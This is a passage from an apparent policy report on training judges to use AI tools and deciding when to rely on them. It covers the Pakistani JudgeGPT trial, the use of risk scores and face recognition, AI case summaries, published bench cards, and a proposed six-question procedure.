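UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a much smaller course, held over three days in Bangkok for 27 judges from 13 countries. An instructor can go through each judge's mistakes in a group of that size, but not in a course for 100,000 people. CEPEJ, a Council of Europe body, adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which deal with generative assistants.

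American federal judges receive a printed handbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. This edition is the first to include a guide to AI. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) offers state judges short "bench cards" on AI-generated evidence. It and the Thomson Reuters Institute also offer free training for different court roles, according to the State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly*.

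Baker and Hobart (2025) argue in the handbook's new *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that judges do not need to be technologists but do "need to know good questions to ask", and they supply dozens. The table compares their guide with the UNESCO draft and the published descriptions of the Oxford course.

| Skill | UNESCO's draft guidelines | UNESCO and Oxford course | Baker and Hobart's guide |
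|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error rates | Courts should adopt tools that are open about their margin of error | Covers how to evaluate outputs; the descriptions do not mention error rates | Judges should ask for the rates of false positives and false negatives, and how they relate to the case |
| Spotting a poor fit | Judges should know a tool's purpose and limits | Scenarios on risk assessment and other tools | Judges should ask whether the tool was built and tested for this use, and on what data |
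| Resisting deference | Judges should not rely entirely on AI | Covers overreliance and the difference between assisting a judge and replacing one | Warns that judges may give numbers too much weight |
| Writing reasons | Parties should learn how the output informed the decision | Covers the right to a reasoned decision | Judges should ask whether the record would allow an appeal court to review the decision |

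Baker and Hobart's guide covers fit best of the three. One of its questions is whether the factors behind an output "in fact reflect the case and parties in question". A judge who asked this about the robbery defendant would open the court file and find that the supposedly pending charge is closed. But the guide has dozens of questions, and a bail judge with a few minutes for each defendant will not get through them.

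In addition to their questions about error rates, a judge should ask for the local base rate, because error rates alone do not show how often a flag is right.

Baker and Hobart write in the guide that more detailed and layered algorithms are generally likely to be more accurate, though harder to explain. This could also mislead a judge who applied it to risk scores, because in the studies of criminal records described earlier, short tables of points often predicted reoffending about as well as complex models.

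### The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A busy judge may know the right questions and still not ask them. In a trial with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, Mehmood and colleagues followed judges for months after their training. The 1,559 participants were about half of the country's trial judges. Before the trial, only about a quarter reported any familiarity with language models such as ChatGPT.

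A computer assigned the judges at random to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Course | Access to JudgeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | Yes |
| General training with access | 180 | Technology and law in general | Yes |
| Control | 182 | Technology and law in general | No |

The targeted group was the largest because the academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the training. The control group also took a course, which was a good design choice because any difference between the groups might otherwise have come from instructors' attention or the prospect of a certificate.

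JudgeGPT used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which are now old. When a judge asked a question, the system searched 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passed the ten most relevant excerpts to the model, and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open.

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with take-home assignments and a final project. Judges practised using the tool for legal research, summarising and drafting. The instructors showed them helpful and problematic answers, warned them about bias and invented citations, and taught them to check answers against the sources.

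Access without the targeted training had little effect. Judges with general training sent about 25 prompts each, while those with targeted training sent about 212. Mehmood and colleagues describe the overall increase in use as fourfold, though the figure depends on the measure. By week 40, the judges with targeted training had logged in about three times as often and sent more than four times as many prompts.

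The targeted training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving and summarising text, and less for answering open legal questions. The instructors had warned that open questions were risky because the model may invent an answer, so the judges seem to have followed their advice.

A judge who has learned to check citations may still miss a fact that a summary leaves out, such as the driver's change of mind in the earlier car search example.

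In about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input from them. In another fifth, they asked it to carry out a task after they had apparently settled the legal conclusion themselves. Targeted training seems to have moved judges towards the second kind of use, which is encouraging, although a judge who settles a conclusion first may still use the tool to find arguments for it.

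### More cases resolved

Mehmood and colleagues also used court records to examine whether districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. They counted the judges in each district who took the targeted course in March and April 2024, and compared the number of cases resolved that year with earlier years. The median district, where about 20% of judges had taken the course, resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none had, equal to 6.3% of the average district's total.

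Appeals did not rise, as they might have if the faster decisions had been worse. For every increase of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. That reduction is less than 1% of the usual rate, and Mehmood and colleagues treat it as only suggestive.

The 6.3% increase in resolved cases is surprisingly large. If 20% of judges produced all of it, each of them resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.20). But judges with targeted training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided about 27 cases a week. One prompt for every five cases seems unlikely to save that much time, so the course may also have changed how judges worked without the tool.

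The district comparison is also weaker than the comparison between individual judges. A district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many had volunteered, which was not random. Districts with many trained judges looked similar beforehand to those with few, and their results had not been diverging in earlier years, so a large bias is less likely. But the court records end in December 2024, before the other two groups took their course. The 6.3% therefore combines the effects of the tool and the training, and there is no way to tell from it how much came from each.

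When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial in 2024, they listed the quality of judgments as a main outcome and the number of cases resolved as a secondary one. To measure quality, they had a language model compare rulings each judge wrote before and after the course, without telling it which came first. The model rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, but the difference was too uncertain to show that the training improved quality. Two Pakistani lawyers who repeated some of the comparisons agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

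This is a reasonable way to grade writing but a poor way to find out whether a judge reached the right result, because a model can write good reasons for a wrong decision. Appeals are also an incomplete check in cases about liberty, since a man whom a judge wrongly detains for three weeks may be free before an appeal court could hear him. Rulings by Pakistan's High Courts would be better evidence, but they may take several years.

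Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT. They valued the extra cases decided at what it would cost to pay more judges to decide them. They did not subtract anything for wrong decisions, because the trial did not measure those.

The trial also did not give judges wrong advice and count how many noticed, so it did not measure the skill that matters most here. JudgeGPT is not a risk score, and the trial did not examine whether trained judges made better use of predictions when setting bail or choosing a sentence. The trial is good evidence that six lectures with exercises can change judges' habits for most of a year, but it is still unknown whether those habits protect a defendant from a wrong output.

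### Training in statistics and economics

In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the tests for admitting scientific evidence. Most considered a method's error rate useful, but only 4% showed a clear understanding of what an error rate is.

Statistics can be much easier to interpret correctly when a court presents them as counts of people instead of probabilities. In *Communicating Statistical Information* (2000), Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues gave German legal professionals and law students criminal case files with a DNA match. When the statistics were probabilities, 13% of the professionals and less than 1% of the students worked out the chance that the suspect was the source of the DNA. Those figures were 68% and 44% when the same statistics were given as counts.

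For example, suppose an expert testifies that a random person has a 0.001% probability of matching a DNA profile. It sounds nearly certain that the suspect left the DNA. Now suppose the expert instead says that one person in 100,000 has this profile, and that 500,000 men live in the area. About five innocent men there would match, in addition to the man who left the DNA, so without other evidence, the chance that the suspect is the source is about one in six.

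People can learn to convert probabilities into counts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001) compared a computer course that taught students this method with one that taught them to use a formula. Students who learned to use counts did better right after the course and retained more of what they learned weeks later. A judge could use the same method to turn a vendor's error rates into a table of counts for 1,000 defendants.

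Both studies are encouraging, but the tasks had a single correct answer and the participants knew they had to calculate something. A judge reading a probation report has to notice that a calculation is needed. Only 27 participants in the German study were legal professionals, and none was deciding a real case.

The best evidence that a course can change real rulings comes from a two-week economics course founded by the law professor Henry Manne, which nearly half of American federal judges attended from 1976 onwards. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterwards, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. Judges chose whether and when to attend, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, but the study covered many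 years of real decisions.

The finding about sentences shows that a course can change how severe judges are as well as how well they reason. If an instructor teaching risk scores illustrates every lesson with a released defendant who went on to kill someone, judges may understand false negatives better but also become more inclined to detain everybody. The practice cases should therefore include wrongful detentions and wrongful releases in realistic proportions, and the course's designers should check whether detention rates change afterwards.

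### Practice on closed cases

A course could let judges practise on closed bail cases. Each judge would read the file and the risk score, estimate the defendant's risk, make an order and then learn what happened. Judges rarely get this kind of feedback in their ordinary work.

Judges can learn the wrong lesson from feedback about single cases, however. Suppose a judge correctly estimates that a defendant has a 20% risk of reoffending, releases him, and learns that he committed a burglary. If the instructor marks the release as a mistake, the judge may start detaining similar defendants, although four out of five would not have reoffended. In the online experiment that used cases from Broward County, participants who learned the outcome after every case still made poor use of the program's advice.

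Feedback on groups of cases is better. After 100 cases, a judge might learn that 12 (30%) of the 40 defendants the judge had given about a 50% chance of reoffending did reoffend, so the judge had been overestimating the risk. The instructor could also show how accurate the tool was for the same 40 people, and whether the judge's departures from its score were more accurate.

The files should come mainly from lenient judges. Outcomes are known only for defendants who were released, and strict judges release few high-risk defendants, so files from those judges would give participants little practice with the hardest cases.

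Planted errors avoid the problem of chance because the instructor knows the right answer. The instructor changes one thing that a careful judge can find in a closed file or in the tool's report, and could use different errors to train different skills.

| Skill | What the instructor plants | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading error rates | A report that calls the tool "92% accurate" for an event that happens to 5% of people | Notice that a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate |
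| Spotting a poor fit | A burglar who now uses a wheelchair, with a score based only on his record | Give the score less weight and explain why |
| Resisting deference | A score that counts a charge as pending, with the dismissal on page 14 of the court file | Correct the input and ask for a new score |
| Writing reasons | A draft ruling that detains a man because he "is a high-risk individual" | Replace the label with facts that the law allows the court to consider |

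Airport security offers a precedent. Screening software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and immediately shows screeners whether they missed one. Real weapons are so rare that screeners might otherwise go months without finding any and get little practice at spotting them.

Experiencing a tool's failures can make people check its advice more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with help from a system that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that these could occur. The first group later checked more of the information behind the system's advice. But some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis, and results from a simulated plant may not apply to judges deciding bail.

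The difference between hearing about an error and making one may help explain why the written warnings described earlier had so little effect. A judge who detained the wrong man in an exercise after missing the dismissal on page 14 has a particular reason to read that far next time.

### A trial of training for bail judges

Courts could test these methods before adopting them. A trial might recruit 450 judges who already receive risk scores and randomly assign them to three equal groups. Each group would get six hours of teaching, so the groups would differ only in what they were taught and how.

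- **General course:** lectures on technology and law, as in Pakistan's control group.
- **Lectures on the tool:** lectures on its error rates, limits and inputs, and on writing reasons, with printed examples.
- **Practice:** a short lecture on the same topics, followed by closed cases with planted errors and feedback.

Counting how often judges override the score would not measure whether training works, because judges can override good scores as well as bad ones. Asking them to look for errors would not work either, because they would then look harder than usual.

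The researchers could instead prepare two versions of each test file. In both, the report lists a pending charge and gives the defendant a score of 5. The court file confirms that the charge is pending in one version, but shows in the other that a court dismissed it last year. Each judge would see only one version of any file, chosen at random, and would decide only whether to detain the defendant.

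Judges who check the file will detain fewer people in the version where the charge is a mistake, while judges who read only the report will treat both versions the same. The gap between the two detention rates therefore measures how much judges check the file. These figures are invented.

| | Detained when the charge is pending | Detained when the charge is a mistake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
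| After training that makes judges distrust every score | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| After training that makes judges check | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In both of the lower rows, judges detain fewer people because of the mistake, so the two kinds of training would look equally effective in a trial that used only the mistaken files. The gap shows that only one of them made judges better at telling a sound score from a faulty one.

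Each judge could decide 30 files, with four of each version scattered among 22 ordinary ones. If faulty files were much more common, judges would soon guess the purpose of the test. With 150 judges in each group, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between two groups' gaps. A smaller benefit could still matter to defendants, but detecting it would take more judges or more files.

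The judges would also write a short paragraph of reasons for each order. Lawyers who did not know which course a judge had taken would mark whether the reasons repeated the planted mistake and whether those reasons would support the order without the score. The researchers could change only the defendant's race in some files to find out whether judges check high scores as carefully for Black defendants as for white ones.

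The most important test would come six months later, after the novelty has worn off. It should use new files and new kinds of mistake, such as a wrong birth date or a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. If judges caught only mistaken pending charges, they would have learned to spot one kind of error but not to check files routinely. The researchers should never plant errors in live cases, because a missed error could put someone in jail.

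The results of this trial might not carry over to real cases. Judges who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they do on a crowded court day, so the files should come with a realistic time limit. Volunteers may also be keener to learn than their colleagues. If the practice course worked, a court system could offer it to the other two groups and then check whether errors in real cases became less common.

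### Whether training breeds false confidence

Training could make judges more confident without making them more skilled, which might be worse than no training. A judge who knows nothing about risk scores may treat them with caution or ask for an expert, whereas one who has finished a course may feel able to interpret them alone. A court might also buy a riskier tool because its judges have been trained.

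There is some reason to worry that training may raise judges' confidence more than their skill. In Pakistan, judges with access to JudgeGPT became more supportive of using AI in their work, by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and those who also received targeted training became more likely to think that such a course would raise productivity. Neither change shows that they became better at judging the tool's answers. In Gatowski and colleagues' survey, about half of the state judges felt that their education had prepared them for scientific evidence, but only 4% could explain an error rate.

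Certificates make the problem worse if they record only that someone finished a course. The Oxford course awards a certificate of completion, and an organisation can meet the EU's weakened AI literacy duty without testing what its staff have learned. A prosecutor could then defend a faulty score by pointing out that the judge had completed the training.

The objection is strongest against courses that consist of lectures, because judges can follow every lecture without discovering what they would have missed. Practice with planted errors works against false confidence by showing judges their own mistakes. The proposed trial could measure this. After the last file, the researchers would tell the judges that some reports contained mistakes and ask what share they thought they had caught. If the lecture group believed they had caught 70% but had caught 35%, while the practice group believed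 they had caught 55% and had caught 50%, the practice course would have produced both more skill and a more realistic view of that skill.

Practice can also mislead judges if they could find every planted error themselves. A judge who learns to catch nine out of ten might conclude that careful reading is enough, but reading the file would not have revealed the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation score. The course should therefore include some faults that the file does not reveal. The correct answer for these would be that the judge cannot tell whether the score is sound and needs to know who has checked the calculation.

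## A procedure for deciding when to rely

A trained judge still has to decide, often within minutes, what to do with a particular output. The six questions below arrange the earlier findings on validation, private facts, challenge and reasons in an order a judge could follow. Evidence supports parts of this procedure, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and a court could reasonably set some of its limits differently.

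### Six questions in order

| Question | Answers that bar reliance | Answers that reduce the weight | Answers that allow ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is this use lawful? | A statute, rule or higher court forbids it for this decision | The law allows the output only alongside other factors | The law allows it for this decision |
| 2. What exactly does the output predict or claim? | Nobody can say, or someone offers it as proof of more than it claims | It is a label with no rate attached, or it merges several outcomes | It gives the rate of a defined event, or makes a claim the judge can check at its source |
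| 3. Was the tool validated here, for people like this one? | Nobody independent has tested it, or it has a known fault that affects this output | The tests come from elsewhere or include few people like this one | Independent local tests include people like this one and give error rates |
| 4. What do I know that it does not? | An important input is wrong, or a missing fact makes past cases a poor guide to this one | A missing fact probably matters, but nobody knows how much | The inputs are right and no important fact is missing |
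| 5. Can the parties challenge it? | A party does not know of the output or cannot see what went into it | The parties have the inputs and test results but cannot examine the method | The parties have all of these, and an expert if the case needs one |
| 6. Would my reasons stand without it? | The other facts could not legally justify the order | They could, but only just | They clearly could |

If an answer bars reliance, the judge sets the output aside and decides on the remaining evidence, unless someone can fix the problem, for example by correcting an input and running the tool again. If the output has reduced weight, the judge can treat it as a reason to look more closely at the file or as added support for a view that other facts already support, but cannot use it to settle a close case. In ordinary use, the judge takes the stated rate as a starting estimate and adjusts it for what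 the tool leaves out. The judge may then use the output to choose between two orders that the other facts could both justify.

Sometimes nobody in court will be able to answer a judge's question about the tool. Baker and Hobart write that judges "might well be skeptical" of a tool if the party relying on it cannot answer their questions. Under this procedure, a judge whose question goes unanswered at least gives the tool's output less weight.

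A judge who sets a tool's output aside must predict unaided, which many judges in New York did badly. The procedure therefore does not bar a tool merely for being imperfect.

The last question is whether the facts the judge lists are legally sufficient for the order without the tool's output. Other people can check the answer, unlike the assurance in *Loomis* that the judge would have made the same order anyway. The question also applies to refusals that expose someone to serious harm. The Spanish judge who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order could have asked whether the refusal would stand without VioGén's rating.

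### A high risk score after a broken neck

Suppose Daniel Hale is charged with burgling three flats by climbing onto their balconies. A week after the last burglary, he fell from a roof and broke his neck. He now cannot move his legs and has little use of his hands. His score for a new arrest is 5 out of 6, and in this county 45 of every 100 people released with that score were arrested again before trial.

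The law allows the judge to consider the score, the county has validated the tool, and the defence has the table of points. The decision depends on what the judge knows that the tool does not take into account. Every input is correct, but none concerns health, so Hale would have had the same score the day before his fall. The 45% figure is based on people nearly all of whom could climb stairs. The judge should not rely on the score as evidence that Hale will commit another burglary, and should release him on conditions.

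Hale could still threaten a witness by phone. If prosecutors had accused him of directing a gang of burglars by phone, his injury would barely change the risk, and the score would keep most of its weight. The injury also makes it harder for him to get to court, but a video link would solve that without jailing him.

Baker and Hobart warn about "outliers", cases so unlike the training data that an algorithm's results become unpredictable. Hale's case is harder to spot than these because he looks like an ordinary repeat burglar on every fact the tool records, and only the people in the courtroom can see how he differs.

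Real tools have the same gap. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) lists eight factors, such as missed court dates, recent convictions and having a phone, and none concerns health. In Minnesota, a recent injury could make a score worse. The *Minnesota Pretrial Evaluation Form and Assessment Tool-Revised (MNPAT-R)* (2024), from the Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office, adds six points for anyone who works or studies less than 20 hours a week, with exceptions that include people on public income assistance. A man who lost his job because of an injury and is not yet receiving benefits would apparently get the six points.

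A 2024 Louisiana law allows parole hearings only for prisoners whom a tool called TIGER rates as low risk, so the parole board cannot consider what the rating leaves out about anyone else. ProPublica reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years on drug charges. Officials cancelled his parole hearing two months before it was due because TIGER had rated him a moderate risk. The rating depends mostly on facts about a prisoner's past, which cannot change, and the tool's developers had designed it to help choose classes and counselling.

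The board might have refused Alexander anyway, since using a wheelchair does not prevent someone from selling drugs. But in 2021 it had heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, the warden praised Allen's work in prison, and the board released him. Nearly four years later, he had not violated his parole. His success does not prove that the rating was wrong, because many people with a moderate rating never reoffend, but his case shows the kind of evidence that the board can no longer hear from prisoners like Alexander.

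### A face match as the main evidence of murder

Suppose a street camera films a man shooting someone outside a bar. Police use software to compare the gunman's face with five million driving licence photos, and it returns a list of similar faces. The defendant is third on the list and owns a black jacket like the gunman's, but nothing else connects him to the crime. The prosecutor wants the officer who ran the search to tell the jury that the software "matched" him.

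Whether a judge should rely on the output depends on what it shows, which here is only that certain photos resemble the image from the camera. Suppose the software lists every photo above a certain similarity, and one innocent person in 500,000 exceeds that level. On average, the search would then list ten innocent people. Even if the gunman is also on the list, each of the eleven has only about a 9% chance of being the gunman, if nothing else distinguishes them. If one person in ten owns such a jacket, the jacket raises the chance that the defendant is the gunman to about 50%, which is far too low for a murder conviction.

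The judge should therefore bar the prosecution from presenting the list as an identification. Without that identification, the jacket cannot support a conviction, and the case should not go to the jury. Calling the result a "match" would make matters worse. Jawwaad Johnson, who directs the Center for Jury Studies at the National Center for State Courts, told Thomson Reuters that people often treat AI outputs as factual.

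If the defendant is guilty, this ruling frees a murderer, so police should look for other evidence long before trial. The list can give them names to investigate. Phone records might place the defendant at the bar, or a lawful search might find the gun, and a conviction could then rest on that evidence. If a witness picked him out of a set of photographs, that would add less than it seems, since he was included for looking like the gunman.

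A similar confusion arose at an earlier stage of a real murder case in Cleveland, Ohio. A detective investigating the killing of Blake Story applied for a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home, stating that police had "received an identification" of him but not mentioning face recognition. According to *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting Tolbert from the ACLU, NACDL and Innocence Project, the face recognition search had returned photos of several people. Every page of the results carried a warning to treat them only as investigative leads.

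Police found a handgun in the apartment, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reported that Judge Richard McMonagle compared the face match to an anonymous tip, which is not enough by itself for a warrant. He excluded the evidence from the search, and prosecutors appealed.

The brief goes further than it needs to when it calls face recognition "inherently unreliable". It counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests, but that does not show how often the technology fails without the number of searches. A list of twenty people that includes the killer is useful to a detective. The problem in Tolbert's case was that the application presented a list as an identification, so the judge who issued the warrant had no chance to assess it.

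The National Center for State Courts' *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* introduces a bench card, a short reference sheet for judges reviewing such applications. It lists face recognition among the tools that call for extra scrutiny even when a judge must decide quickly. A judge who reads that police "received an identification" can ask who or what made it, and how many other people were on the list of possible matches.

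### A sentencing summary that leaves out mitigation

Suppose a woman pleads guilty to stabbing her partner, who survived. The sentencing file has 400 pages, and a generative AI assistant summarises it in two. The summary covers the wound, the plea and an earlier conviction for assault, but omits a psychologist's report describing years of violence by the partner. That violence is mitigation, a fact that may justify a lighter sentence.

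The summary omits the psychologist's report, but every sentence in it is true, so checking it for invented facts would find nothing wrong. A judge who has read only the summary would also miss the omission when asking "What do I know that it does not?" Whether to rely on the summary therefore depends on whether the parties can challenge it. The defence lawyer knows about the report and could notice within a minute that it is missing, but only if the court shares the summary.

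The judge should give the summary to both sides before the hearing, use it only as a guide to the file, and read the reports on the defendant in full. Until the judge has read those reports, the judge should not use the summary to conclude that the file lacks something, such as significant mitigation. If the court will not share the summary, the judge should not rely on it. Sharing it does not give complete protection, since an overworked defence lawyer may not read it closely.

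Rules on telling the parties about a judge's use of AI differ widely. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* lists guidance from many countries. South Korean guidelines call for judges to give sufficient information about their use of AI when it significantly affects a defendant's rights. The High Court of Kerala, in India, directs courts to record every use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. In England and Wales, judges need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so the woman's lawyer might never learn that the summary existed.

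Reading the file may not be enough if AI has also helped to write it. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* lists summarising case files as a promising use for police. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a 2024 memo from Seattle prosecutors about a police report, drafted with an AI tool, that wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. A court's summary of such a report could be accurate and still repeat the error. When a disputed fact matters to the sentence, the judge should trace it to a recording, an original document or a witness.

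### Reasons that weigh a score and reasons that defer to it

In Daniel Hale's case, the judge could give these reasons:

> The pretrial report gives Mr Hale a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest. In this county, 45 of every 100 people released with that score were arrested again before trial. The score reflects his age, his two burglary convictions and one missed hearing. I have checked these facts against the court file, and they are correct. I give the score no weight in deciding whether he would commit another burglary. Dr Osei's report, which the prosecution accepts, shows that he cannot move his legs and has little use of his hands. The score does not account for health, and nobody has shown that it predicts anything about people with such injuries. He could still threaten a witness by phone, but I have seen no sign that he has tried, and an order not to contact the witnesses is enough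 to address that risk. Because he has missed a hearing before and now has difficulty travelling, he will attend by video. I release him on these conditions. If he recovers substantially, the prosecution may ask me to reconsider.

A judge who merely defers might write this instead:

> Mr Hale's score of 5 out of 6 places him in the high-risk category. I have considered this validated assessment together with his criminal record and all the circumstances, including his medical condition. I see no reason to depart from the recommendation. He poses a high risk to the community, and I order his detention.

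| | Reasons that weigh the score | Reasons that defer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | A new arrest before trial, for 45 people in 100 | "High-risk" |
| Inputs | Names them and confirms that they are correct | Does not mention them |
| Criminal record | Treats it as part of the score | Counts it twice, in the score and again beside it |
| Injury | Explains how it changes the risk of burglary | Mentions it without explaining its effect |
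| Weight | None on burglary, with a reason | Enough to decide the case, with no reason |
| Alternatives to jail | Matches a condition to each remaining risk | Considers none |
| Grounds for appeal | The prosecution can dispute the medical evidence or the conditions | The defence can find no specific claim to dispute |

The deferential passage could apply to almost any defendant if someone changed the name and score. It also treats the recommendation as the default, so only a departure from it needs a reason.

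If Hale had only broken his wrist, the judge could use the score in the ordinary way. In the reasons, the judge would take 45% as the starting estimate and explain why supervision would or would not be enough. The judge would also have to name the facts that could justify detention without the score, such as three burglaries in a month.

The longer passage commits the judge to facts that others can check. If Dr Osei's report does not describe those injuries, the prosecution can show that. Good reasons still do not prove that the judge thought the case through, because a language model could have written the passage.

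### How published bench cards compare

Bench cards for risk scores mostly explain how to read a particular tool. In *Five Guardrails Every Court Needs for AI* (2026), MacKenzie, a retired judge, proposes general rules instead. The table compares these rules with two bench cards.

| Question | New York City's card | Minnesota's card | MacKenzie's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Not covered | Prints the state's rule on release | Cites due process and the rules on expert evidence |
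| Meaning of the output | Returning for every court date, with rates from 30 to 96 in 100 | Attending every hearing and committing no new offence, with no rates | Requires documentation of how inputs produce outputs |
| Validation | Based on 1.6 million city cases, with no error rates | Calls the score "validated", with no figures | Requires independent tests, with error rates for each demographic group |
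| Missing facts | Notes that other factors may raise or lower the likelihood | Lists facts outside the score, such as victims' comments | Warns judges not to let a tool narrow their inquiry |
| Challenge | Shows the points for each factor | Shows the points for each item | Requires access for the defence |
| Reasons | Not covered | Not covered | Judges must explain what weight they gave the output |

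New York City's card is the clearest about what a score means. It states that 62 of every 100 people with a score between 12 and 15 return for every court date, which a judge is less likely to misunderstand than "medium risk". Minnesota's card usefully puts the law beside the score, including the rule that judges must release people unless this would endanger the public or fail to secure their attendance. But the Minnesota score combines missed hearings and new offences in one total, so a judge cannot tell from it whether a defendant needs a reminder by text message or is likely to hurt someone.

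Cards for generative AI focus on false content and personal responsibility. The Illinois Supreme Court (2024) reminds judges that they remain responsible for their decisions, and advises them to review AI text thoroughly and check citations. Its sheet includes a sample prompt for summarizing a legal brief, but does not mention that a summary may omit something important. The National Center for State Courts' cards on evidence list questions about an item's source, chain of custody and verification (*AI-generated evidence*). These questions are better suited to a recording that someone may have altered than to a score or a list of similar faces.

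The six questions differ from these cards, and from the dozens of questions in Baker and Hobart's guide, mainly because each answer is tied to a specific action. For example, a judge who learns that nobody has tested a tool on people like the defendant also learns what to do about it. The rules linking answers to actions are the least tested part of the procedure, since no study shows that these particular rules lead to better decisions.

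MacKenzie's stricter rule is that no judge should rely on an algorithm that nobody can explain, and courts should not use a tool to take away someone's liberty if its owner keeps it secret. This rule seems better for risk scores, because readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones. It is harder to defend for DNA software. If a well-tested program shows that an innocent prisoner's DNA is not on the weapon, a judge who refused to consider the result because the method is too complex would keep that person in prison.

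### Whether busy courts have the time

Bail judges make many rapid decisions with limited information, as *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021) notes. If the questions took three minutes per case, a court that hears 60 bail cases a day would need three more hours. Examining evidence can take much longer. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* warns that courts could become extremely slow if every disputed voicemail, video or screenshot needed a forensic investigation, and that people who cannot afford experts could be at a disadvantage.

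Judges do not have to repeat most of the work in every case, because an institution can answer the first three questions in advance for defendants similar to the people the tool was tested on. Court staff can put the answers on a card and update it when the law or the tool changes. The judge then usually has to answer only the last three questions.

A judge can also save time by checking mainly the cases where the output could change the order. Suppose 15 of the 60 reports recommend detention. Checking those for three minutes each takes 45 minutes. The judge should also check a few of the other 45, chosen at random, because an error can make a dangerous person's score too low. Checking five would bring the total to an hour. The judge should also check any report that conflicts with their first view of the file.

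An hour a day is still a lot for a crowded court. But the Council on Criminal Justice includes sufficient time in its definition of meaningful human oversight. If a court cannot spare three minutes to check a score before jailing someone because of it, the judge is not really overseeing the tool. Such a court could hire more staff, or use the tool only to identify people it can release quickly. The second option would still need the random checks to protect the public.

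### Whether the questions become a ritual

A tired judge could tick six boxes in ten seconds. The completed form might do harm by making a careless order look careful and giving the judge a defense if the order turns out badly. The Council on Criminal Justice seems to have had a similar worry about its own framework, since it describes the questions as guides, "not inflexible decision trees".

The wording of the form can make it harder for a judge to skip the checks. If the form asks "Have you checked the inputs?", the judge can tick a box without checking anything. If it asks "Which input matters most, and on which page of the court file did you confirm it?", the judge has to open the file or invent an answer that a lawyer can expose. The form should ask for this kind of specific answer whether the judge follows the output or rejects it.

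A court can also review a judge's answers across many cases. If a judge has written "no additional factors" in 98 of 100 cases, either the defendants were unusually alike or the judge stopped looking for other factors. A colleague could reread ten of those files to find out. Appeal courts should treat the form as a record of what the judge considered, not as evidence that the order was right.

These measures may not be enough, because judges can learn to give specific answers as mechanically as they tick boxes. The training trial described earlier could include a group of judges who use the six questions. If they were no better than other judges at telling a sound score from a faulty one, the court should change the questions or drop them.
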